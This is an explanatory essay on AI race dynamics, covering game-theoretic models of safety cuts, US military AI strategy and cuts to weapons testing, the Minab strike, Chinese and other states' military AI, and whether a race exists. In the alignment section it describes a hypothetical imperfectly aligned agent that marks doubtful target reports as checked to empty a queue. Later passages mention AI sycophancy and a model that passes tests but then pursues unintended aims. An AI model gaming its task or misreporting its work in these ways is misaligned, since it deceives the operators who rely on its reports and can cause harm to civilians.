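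For a state with a national goal, enmity depends on the rival and on the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners over a new fighter jet or tank, because losing that race would do them little harm. They have more reason to do so over a technology that might decide a war. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes states in a geopolitical contest as valuing relative capability over absolute safety, because defeat is an immediate threat and loss of control over AI is a future one. States with those priorities have high enmity. But a government that feared extinction far more than second place would have low enmity even towards a state it detested.

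A company that comes second can often still sell its products, so its enmity might be low. But if losing would bankrupt it and it cares only about its own profits, a disaster could be little worse for it than defeat. Its enmity would then be close to 1, even without any hostility toward its rivals. Its owners and employees have more to lose in a disaster than the company does, so its enmity also depends on whose interests guide the decision.

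For a sect or ruling faction, government by its enemies might be as bad as destruction, or worse. Armstrong and colleagues mention the latter case, enmity above 1, but leave it out of their model. Adding it would change the leader's safety very little, because a follower with enmity of 1 has already given up all its precautions. The added danger, which the model does not cover, is that an actor that preferred ruin to defeat might cause a disaster on purpose.

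A project that cares only about preventing harm would have enmity close to 0, because a rival's safe win would suit it almost as well as its own. Two such projects would choose complete safety however close they were. Such a project might still race because it expected its rival to be careless. Enmity concerns only a rival's *safe* victory, so this is a different motive, but it could lead to some of the same behaviour. If a hostile follower were close behind, the project would have to cut its own safety or let a less careful rival win.

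### One prize and one winner

In these one-off races somebody always wins, so a team that slows down only helps a rival win. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers what happens if both sides can pause and nobody builds the dangerous system. Neither side then gains by breaking the pause once the chance of disaster reaches a threshold: the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses while both pause. It matters again as soon as one side suspects the other of continuing in secret.

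In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the single prize with profits that continue throughout the race. Two firms can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that has gone far enough pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist.

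Secrecy makes restraint harder in this setting, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. This effect differs from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the race happens only once and competitors use information to see how close they are. In a continuing race, competitors can also use information to see whether their rival is still holding back.

The winner might also share the prize. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by companies to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose two companies have enmity of 1, each promises half the prize, and each regards the donated half as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, even though their feelings toward each other haven't changed. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32. The result depends on both companies believing that the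 winner will pay.

### Safety that costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. Some precautions save at least as much time as they take, as when testing finds a fault that would have stopped the system from working. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down. With enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader could then choose safety of 0.5 and still win, because the follower would gain no speed by going below 0.3. The chance of disaster would be 50 per cent instead of 80. Goals would still affect the precautions that slow a team down, but they would have less influence on its overall level of safety.

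The trade-off can also depend on how many competitors there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, but only when there are few firms, and raises it when there are many.

Better safety techniques can even backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how states may take more risks with a technology once it is safer. A state that had avoided using its most powerful weapon might decide that it was now safe enough to use, although much of the danger remained.

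### A disaster that everyone counts equally

In the basic models, a disaster is equally bad for every competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy cuts safety further against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. The assumption about democracies is based on evidence that they take more care to avoid casualties in war, which may not carry over to AI accidents. Rivals would also cut safety further against a faction that expected to survive a disaster, or a government that ignored deaths abroad.

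Researchers disagree more about how much the size of a disaster matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race between equally capable states, where luck plays only a small part, the model makes racing the only stable outcome until a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, only pausing is stable. Between those values either outcome can last, so it matters whether the states trust each other.

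Armstrong's model already allows for a catastrophe worse than defeat, though Roussel and colleagues present this possibility as a departure from it. In Armstrong's model, a worse disaster means lower enmity. The two thresholds correspond to enmity of about 0.39 and 0.10.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared catastrophe would not deter competitors once a race is under way. If a rival will deploy its AI anyway, a competitor faces the same catastrophe whether or not it waits, so waiting only gives up its chance of winning. Dziuda gave UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, a similar explanation of why firms might keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

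Researchers disagree about whether one competitor's caution reduces the total danger. It does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a careful leader can win, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, because both states can pause. Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to doubt that assumption, arguing that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

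All these competitors judge the danger correctly, but Turchin wrote that people would underestimate it. Armstrong and colleagues' model can include this mistake. Suppose the gap is still 0.2 and enmity 0.4, but the follower thinks disaster is half as likely as it really is. If the leader still chooses safety of 0.5, the follower values winning at about 0.65 and losing at 0.45, so it would overtake. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.2, where the follower can't win even with no precautions. This raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent, the same as if the follower judged the danger correctly but had enmity of 1. An observer who saw only the leader's low safety couldn't tell whether the follower was hostile or mistaken.

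## National goals: the United States military

Pete Hegseth runs the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. In a January 2026 memo to its senior leaders, he described military AI as a race and told them to accept some risk from the technology for the sake of speed. Governments rarely come this close to stating openly how they weigh the risk of losing against the risk of a disaster. Hegseth had already cut most of the staff of the office that checks whether American weapons work.

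### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) dated the memo 9 January and released it on 12 January, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*. Hegseth begins by citing an executive order by President Trump that makes it American policy to maintain and extend the country's global dominance in AI. He adds, without naming any adversary, that the US military already leads its adversaries in using AI and must build on that lead. He expects the race to continue "for the foreseeable future", so the strategy sets no point at which the military would be far enough ahead to slow down.

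Hegseth announced seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The website GenAI.mil gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. Every project must report progress monthly and hold its first demonstration within six months.

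Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He then directs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to measure how fast the projects deploy their systems, how much people use AI systems, and how much the systems help with missions. Future funding will depend mainly on these results. The memo contains no instruction to measure accidents, errors or harm to civilians, although its classified annexes might. A system that failed rarely but disastrously could score well for years, although one that failed often would presumably score badly for its contribution to missions.

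### What "imperfect alignment" may mean

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If an officer told an imperfectly aligned AI agent to clear a backlog of target reports, the agent might mark doubtful reports as checked because that empties the queue. If Hegseth meant alignment in this sense, he was telling the military to accept AI that sometimes departs from its users' intentions.

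He may instead have meant agreement between offices and policies. Elsewhere in the memo he describes his order as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and tells the AI office to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. Imperfect alignment would then mean that parts of the department moved ahead before settling every detail with each other. This reading fits the surrounding sentences, which are about learning speed and cycle time.

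Hegseth never defines "alignment", but the technical meaning seems slightly more likely because he is writing about AI and treats imperfect alignment as a source of risk. With either meaning, he considers delay the greater danger.

Hegseth compares two risks, and a risk depends on how likely a loss is as well as how large, so his comparison doesn't show how bad he thinks a disaster would be. Enmity in the racing models compares only the sizes of two losses. Suppose an official counts falling behind as a loss of 1 and an AI disaster as a loss of 4, so enmity is 0.25. If moving slowly brings a 50 per cent chance of falling behind and moving fast brings a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.2. The official would choose speed despite considering a disaster four times as bad as falling behind. Whether this was a mistake would depend largely on whether 5 per cent was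 too low, which is the kind of error Turchin had in mind when he wrote that people underestimate the problem.

### Testing as a possible obstacle

Hegseth also calls for a "wartime approach to blockers", meaning whatever delays experiments and the delivery of AI to troops. His list includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". It ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself as a blocker, though the wording is loose enough that he might have meant obstacles to testing. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes a similar list from the speech in which Hegseth announced the strategy, which he followed with "we are blowing up these barriers".

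A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules the department made for itself. It can't waive laws, including the one that requires independent testing of a major weapon before full production. But much of the department's policy on AI safety isn't law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined that policy in October 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* traces the department's ethical principles for AI to a 2020 memo by an earlier secretary of defence. Hegseth doesn't specify which rules the board may waive.

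Congress could add legal requirements. Both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill included provisions on AI governance and on teams to oversee and assess models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University.

The strategy also leaves less time for testing. Hegseth wants the military to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A new model may behave differently from the one it replaces, so earlier test results may no longer apply, and the military would have a month to repeat the tests. Government review of some models before release may make up for some of the lost time.

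In his speech, Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. GAO describes the original concept as a way to make AI safe and trustworthy, partly so that troops would adopt it faster. The memo rules out models with ideological "tuning" and requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", a demand at issue in the department's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth's definition covers two parts of safety, truthfulness and security, but a system can meet it and still fail to do what its operators intended.

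### The cuts to the test office

Hegseth had weakened independent testing more than seven months before the memo. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). By then the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The office oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions. By law no weapon can go into full production without its approval, as CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

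On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended all contractor support within a week.

Sources disagree about the office's earlier size, largely because they count different things. The best-documented figure, from a GAO audit, is 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News gave 118 civilian employees. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff. This lower count may leave out civilians employed by the armed services but assigned to the office, since Hegseth's order sent such staff back.

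The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. Reducing civilian posts to 30 is a cut of 76 per cent from 126, or 72 per cent from 106. A defence official described the cut as "more than 50%", which matches a fall from 94 staff of both kinds to 45.

The office later recovered some civilian posts. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) covers only 89 of the original 126, but it shows where the recovery took place:

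| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber testing almost returned to its earlier size, while land warfare kept about a quarter of its posts. Even with 45 civilian posts, the office had 64 per cent fewer than the 126 it started with.

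The office had cost roughly $377 million a year, according to budget documents cited by CBS News. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million of that, or about 80 per cent. The saving is small for the department as a whole, at about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion budget it later proposed for 2027.

#### What the auditors found

In June 2026, GAO reported that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee testing. The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of contractor support also interrupted the officers' access to test data for about two months. GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

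The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that still others no longer needed oversight. Based on the original 126 authorised civilian posts and the later 45, its workload still rose from about two programmes per post to almost four.

Much new technology now reaches the military by a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Action officers feared the armed services might use this route to avoid testing. The reorganisation also eliminated a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. But the office tests weapons of every kind, so its staffing is only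 indirect evidence of how carefully the military tests AI.

#### The removal of public test reports

The test office publishes an annual report on problems in major weapons. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the unclassified reports from the office's website. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a reasonable concern, because AI makes it easier to search thousands of pages for patterns. But removing the links did little to address it at first. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that anyone could still open the files on the same website on 17 August, and then published links to them.

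Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the law requires a public, unclassified version of the reports. Without the reports, independent researchers and voters would have more difficulty learning which faults testers had found and whether anyone had fixed them. Congress could still receive the reports, so the removal reduced outside scrutiny more than official oversight.

### The responsible-AI office

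Evidence about AI itself comes from GAO's October 2026 audit. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the department's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February. At the time, the department knew of 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each member of the division. The armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the responsible-AI policy, so the division doesn't review every use itself. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the department was restructuring its AI office.

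In 2022 the Defense Department drew up 64 lines of work to put responsible AI into practice. By April 2026 it had not finished 29 of them, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A council that coordinated this work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during that gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating parts of the plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other branches while it set up its own oversight.

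GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know. Four had not identified any operational risks. Four said none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles of responsible AI. Ten uses out of 378 are too few to represent the whole department, and the answers don't show how dangerous any of the systems were. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, so the January strategy can't have caused its results.

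The department agreed to GAO's recommendations that it give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. GAO set no deadline.

### Why the cuts happened

Both cuts came before Hegseth's AI strategy, so the strategy could not have led to them. The council stopped meeting before he took office, and he reduced the test office in May 2025. Officials blamed the council's lapse on competing work, including a government-wide effort to manage risks from AI, so other safety work partly displaced the council's.

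The national goal could still have played a part, because it predated the memo. Hegseth's order to the test office begins with the aim of making the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient "in support of an America First defense strategy". He also complains that some of the office's functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he mentions the savings at the end.

Cutting costs was also a real motive, however. The department acknowledged in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, which led the Trump administration's drive to reduce spending and staff, took part in the internal review. That drive affected the whole department, whose civilian workforce fell by 10.7 per cent between December 2024 and January 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Even the office responsible for speeding up AI lost its technology directorate to the drive, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s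 AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* describes. Officials who wanted only to remove obstacles to AI would have had little reason to cut that office.

The test office lost about three-quarters of its civilian posts, while the department as a whole lost about a tenth of its civilian staff. The general savings drive doesn't explain why the office was cut so much more deeply. According to Warren and Norcross, the department had not given Congress an analysis to justify the reorganisation by May 2026. Hegseth described his priorities in November 2025, when he presented a wider reform of weapons buying. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Defense News. He meant that the military should accept more chance of a programme going wrong in order to get useful weapons to troops sooner.

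The office's history is another reason to doubt that a national goal is enough by itself. Congress created it in 1983, when the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for military superiority. That goal led lawmakers to fund more testing, but the same goal led Hegseth to fund less in 2025. They differed partly because lawmakers thought the greater threat to American strength was weapons that didn't work, while Hegseth thought it was weapons that arrived too late. The savings drive then gave him a chance to act on that view.

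### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military used AI on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth signed the strategy. Maven, which the department established in 2017, identifies objects in images and video. According to GAO, it helps commanders locate objects and directs analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

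A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half. If a person took half an hour to check each one, the checks would require 500 hours of work, or 21 people working the full 24 hours. Planners could have checked many of the targets before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But the faster a system produces targets, the more staff the military needs to check them with the same care.

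One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

AI's part in the strike is in dispute. Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says there is no evidence the software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). He added that a human makes the final decision.

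AI could have contributed even if Palantir is right about its software. Suppose an old record lists a building as a barracks, but it has since become a school. A program that matches the record to the right coordinates makes no technical error, but it helps pass the mistake on to the people who choose targets. If they see hundreds of well-presented targets an hour, they may have less time or inclination to question each one. Ordinary software testing wouldn't reveal this problem. Testers would have to study the records, the software and the people together, at the speed of a real campaign.

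In 2022 the department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and Congress then required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help commanders put such measures into practice. In March 2025, almost a year before the war, American newspapers reported that the department was moving to close the centre and a related policy office. Without the investigation's findings, it's impossible to know whether a stronger centre would have prevented the strike in Minab, so its weakening is better evidence of the department's priorities than of what went wrong there.

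There is also no evidence that the January memo caused the strike. Maven was almost nine years old, and seven weeks is a short time for a policy change to alter how analysts check a target. But the strike shows the kind of harm that can follow when warnings fail to stop a fast operation.

### Why armies test their weapons

An army has its own strong reasons to want reliable AI. A rifle that jams endangers the soldier holding it, and a targeting system that misses wastes ammunition and leaves the enemy able to fire back. Commanders are also reluctant to depend on a system they don't trust. The Defense Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI presented safety as a way to overcome this reluctance and speed up adoption.

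Testing can also save time, because a fault takes less time to fix when it is found early. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers from the start and test new weapons in repeated small steps. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

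Hegseth's case for speed rests on the same interest in keeping soldiers alive. Troops without a useful weapon are in danger too, and some faults appear only when people use a system in the field. His memo calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". This works well for tools such as translation software, where users soon notice mistakes and developers can correct them, but less well for a system whose worst failure would appear only in a major war, or one that an adversary has secretly learned to deceive.

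An army can also test weapons too little to protect its own soldiers, because the officials who buy a weapon gain from delivering it on time, while the soldiers who use it suffer from its faults. Examples include the M16 and the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. Army officials allegedly misrepresented the Bradley's performance to lawmakers, and in 1986 Congress responded by giving the test office responsibility for live-fire testing. These episodes explain why lawmakers wanted testers who didn't answer to the armed services, and why cuts to the test office matter even if every general wants good equipment.

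The military's interest in reliability is much less effective at preventing harm to people outside it. GAO's auditors were concerned about shortfalls in "effectiveness, suitability, survivability, or lethality", which mainly measure how well a weapon serves the force that uses it. Foreign civilians benefit from some of the same tests, since an accurate weapon is less likely to hit the wrong building. An army also has legal duties towards them and may lose allies if it kills them. But a strike like the one in Minab harms the army far less than it harms the families, so the army's own interest would lead it to spend too little on preventing one.

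Other dangers depend on how a rival reacts. If one country's AI can plan an attack in minutes, its opponent may feel compelled to automate its response. A false alarm could then start a war before anyone has time to catch the error, even if both systems have passed every reliability test. Each country has some reason to avoid such a war, but part of the benefit of its caution goes to the other side.

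A general model could also perform well in military tests and later pursue aims that nobody intended, perhaps outside the military. A military that feared losing control of its own weapons would have reason to look for this problem. However, a company trains the model, and the harm could spread to many other countries. The military would have to pay for research and accept delays that mostly protected other people, while its leaders measured success by speed.

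## National goals: China and other states

China wants AI for much the same reasons as the United States, to strengthen its military and its economy. But Chinese officials and military writers stress human control far more than Pete Hegseth did in his January 2026 strategy memo. It is harder to tell whether they also take more care, because American auditors publish the problems they find in military AI, while outsiders who study China must rely mostly on speeches, newspapers, journal articles and purchasing requests.

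### China's aims

In 2017 China's government set itself the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and coping with demographic change, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The strategy doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions it only cautiously, as something whose "development paths" China will explore.

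China's military goal is more openly competitive. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hope to match or exceed the American military by mid-century. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the military, has made integrating AI a top priority.

In April 2026 a commentary in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, argued that the war in Iran had proved AI's strategic value and urged the PLA to adopt it faster (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). A month earlier, a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, had condemned the use of a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" and called for human control of all relevant weapons (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026).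 Jiang was answering a question about the American military, so his statement was partly a criticism of a rival.

### Human command and reliability

For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for words about AI and command. The number that explicitly gave human commanders the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share giving commanders the final decision grew only slightly, from about 5 to 6 per cent. The usual justification is that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

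Because the military's leadership controls the newspaper, these counts show the leadership's official position, not what officers believe or do. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes a debate in which some military thinkers expected AI to play a larger role, sharing command decisions with human officers. Lim also cites a study of thousands of Chinese procurement requests, which found that the PLA was building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. The study suggested that China's leaders might use AI to compensate for officers they don't fully trust.

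Chinese specialists worry about the reliability of military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to military AI. Many of the specialists feared that untrustworthy systems could kill civilians, attack friendly forces or escalate a war. They also thought the PLA's standards and testing were too weak. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that PLA Daily warned in June 2026 of AI "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. For example, a commander who already favoured an attack might ask an AI system to assess it and get back only supporting evidence.

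American officers have the same practical reasons for testing. The articles show that Chinese specialists know about the problems, but not how much the PLA spends on solving them or whether it has ever delayed a system because of them.

### What party control pays for

The rules for civilian AI are much easier to study. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard issued in 2024 set out how developers should test for violations of this rule and for other problems, including discrimination and privacy violations. Developers had to write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones.

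That is a real safety expense. A ruling party has an obvious reason to demand it, since a popular chatbot that criticised the party could weaken its hold on power. But a model could answer every political question acceptably and still help someone write malicious software. The measures also apply only to services for the public, so they don't govern the PLA's systems.

In the military, the party's wish for control supports the rule that humans command, because the party can appoint, watch and punish the officers who can overrule a machine. Lim found that PLA Daily writers defend human command on operational grounds more than twenty times as often as on grounds of party control, though he cautions that operational language can still serve a political purpose.

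The same wish for control can make military AI less reliable. By January 2026, five of the six officers Xi had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had been removed or placed under investigation. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will be afraid to report bad news. Suppose a brigade has 60 working vehicles but its commander reports 90. An AI system that uses the report to plan an attack will assign the brigade tasks it can't perform, and testing the software alone won't reveal the error. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar are less exposed to this problem than those that rely on officers' reports.

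China's leaders know about false reporting. Military regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, publishes many articles on the quality of data for AI, but Lim found none that connected bad data to officers' fear of political punishment. Military professionals may have missed the connection, or they may see it but be unable to write about it there. Either way, nobody can openly propose a remedy in the newspaper.

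A party concerned with its own survival has good reason to pay for obedient AI and content control, but less reason to pay for independent testers who might embarrass its commanders or for precautions that mainly protect foreigners. It might also fund research on keeping more powerful AI obedient, but an obedient system could still do great harm on its owners' orders.

### Ukraine, Russia and Israel

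States have more to lose from delay when they are at war. The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam the radio links between each other's drones and pilots, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is more likely to hit its target. Arbel and Tokson write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that both countries now use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

Ukraine's defence ministry approved the Saker Scout drone for service in September 2023. The following month, its developer told New Scientist that the drone had carried out fully autonomous attacks on a small scale. Someone had therefore decided that at least some attacks did not need a human to approve the target. Such a drone poses less risk to civilians over a stretch of the front that residents have left than over a town, although it could still attack the wrong soldiers.

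In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the best-known Russian example, the V2U, an attack drone that the agency said could search for and select targets on its own. It identified the drone's small onboard computer, which was powerful enough to run image-recognition software. That makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show how often Russian crews let the drone choose its targets. Neither country has published how often these drones attack the wrong target.

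Israel's case is different because its opponent in Gaza, Hamas, had no comparable AI. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved widespread use of its lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

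By this account, the army tested Lavender on a sample of several hundred, which is large enough to estimate the error rate within a few percentage points. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. A 20-second check of a person's sex would catch few of them. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

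If the officers' account is right, competition in AI can't explain the decision, because Israel was already far ahead. The officers described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. Protecting its own side also gave the army little reason to add better checks, because Lavender's errors would harm Palestinians rather than Israelis.

### Whether there is a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of talking about an AI race as well as of having one. They warned that competitors might neglect safety or come into conflict.

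*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote in 2025 that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he argued that almost only Western writers promote the strong version of the story. Many of them stand to gain from lighter regulation or investments. In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

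The Transformer article, written by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence. A state-led AGI project would need centralised computing power, and China has made no concerted effort to centralise its own. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that says it wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This gap is weak evidence about intentions, however, because Chinese companies have less capital and fewer advanced chips. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

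Others see a real rivalry. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both argued that democracies need to build AGI before authoritarian states do, as *Against racing to AGI* recounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize AGI's importance, so he takes little comfort in China's present restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says Chinese leaders also treat AI as a zero-sum contest, but concedes that outsiders have to infer their intentions from public messages and rule changes. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how American technology controls and China's response reinforce each other.

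Much of this disagreement comes from using "race" for both the pursuit of superintelligence and the military rivalry. There is little public evidence that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes. The paper adds that Washington hasn't raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. The military rivalry is much better documented. Sam Bresnick told Lawfare that Americans worry about China catching up, while Chinese experts worry that they are behind and hope AI will let them leap ahead. Competition for the narrower advantages that concern Turchin, such as better targeting or cyber operations, is real even if there is no race to AGI.

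Arbel and Tokson object to the word for a different reason. They argue that military AI has no finish line, and that a leader's discoveries spread so quickly that developing AI faster may speed up its rivals too. A country could then give up safety for a lead it can't keep.

### How a mistaken belief lowers safety

A government can be wrong about how close its rival is. If the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model has a true lead of 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, it could choose safety of 0.8 (the lead divided by enmity) and still win. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent even though the rival has done nothing to cause this.

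A government can also be wrong about what its rival intends. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the contest over superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. Suppose a state values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 8 | 4 |

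If the state sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival will race, holding back is worth 9 on average and racing is worth 7.6. At 50 per cent, holding back is worth 5 and racing is worth 6. The state switches to racing once it puts the chance above one in three, even if its rival never meant to race.

When one country invests in AI because it believes it is in a race, its rival may respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country's investment looks like aggression to the other and seems to confirm that the race is real. Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race if the American view that there is a race takes hold.

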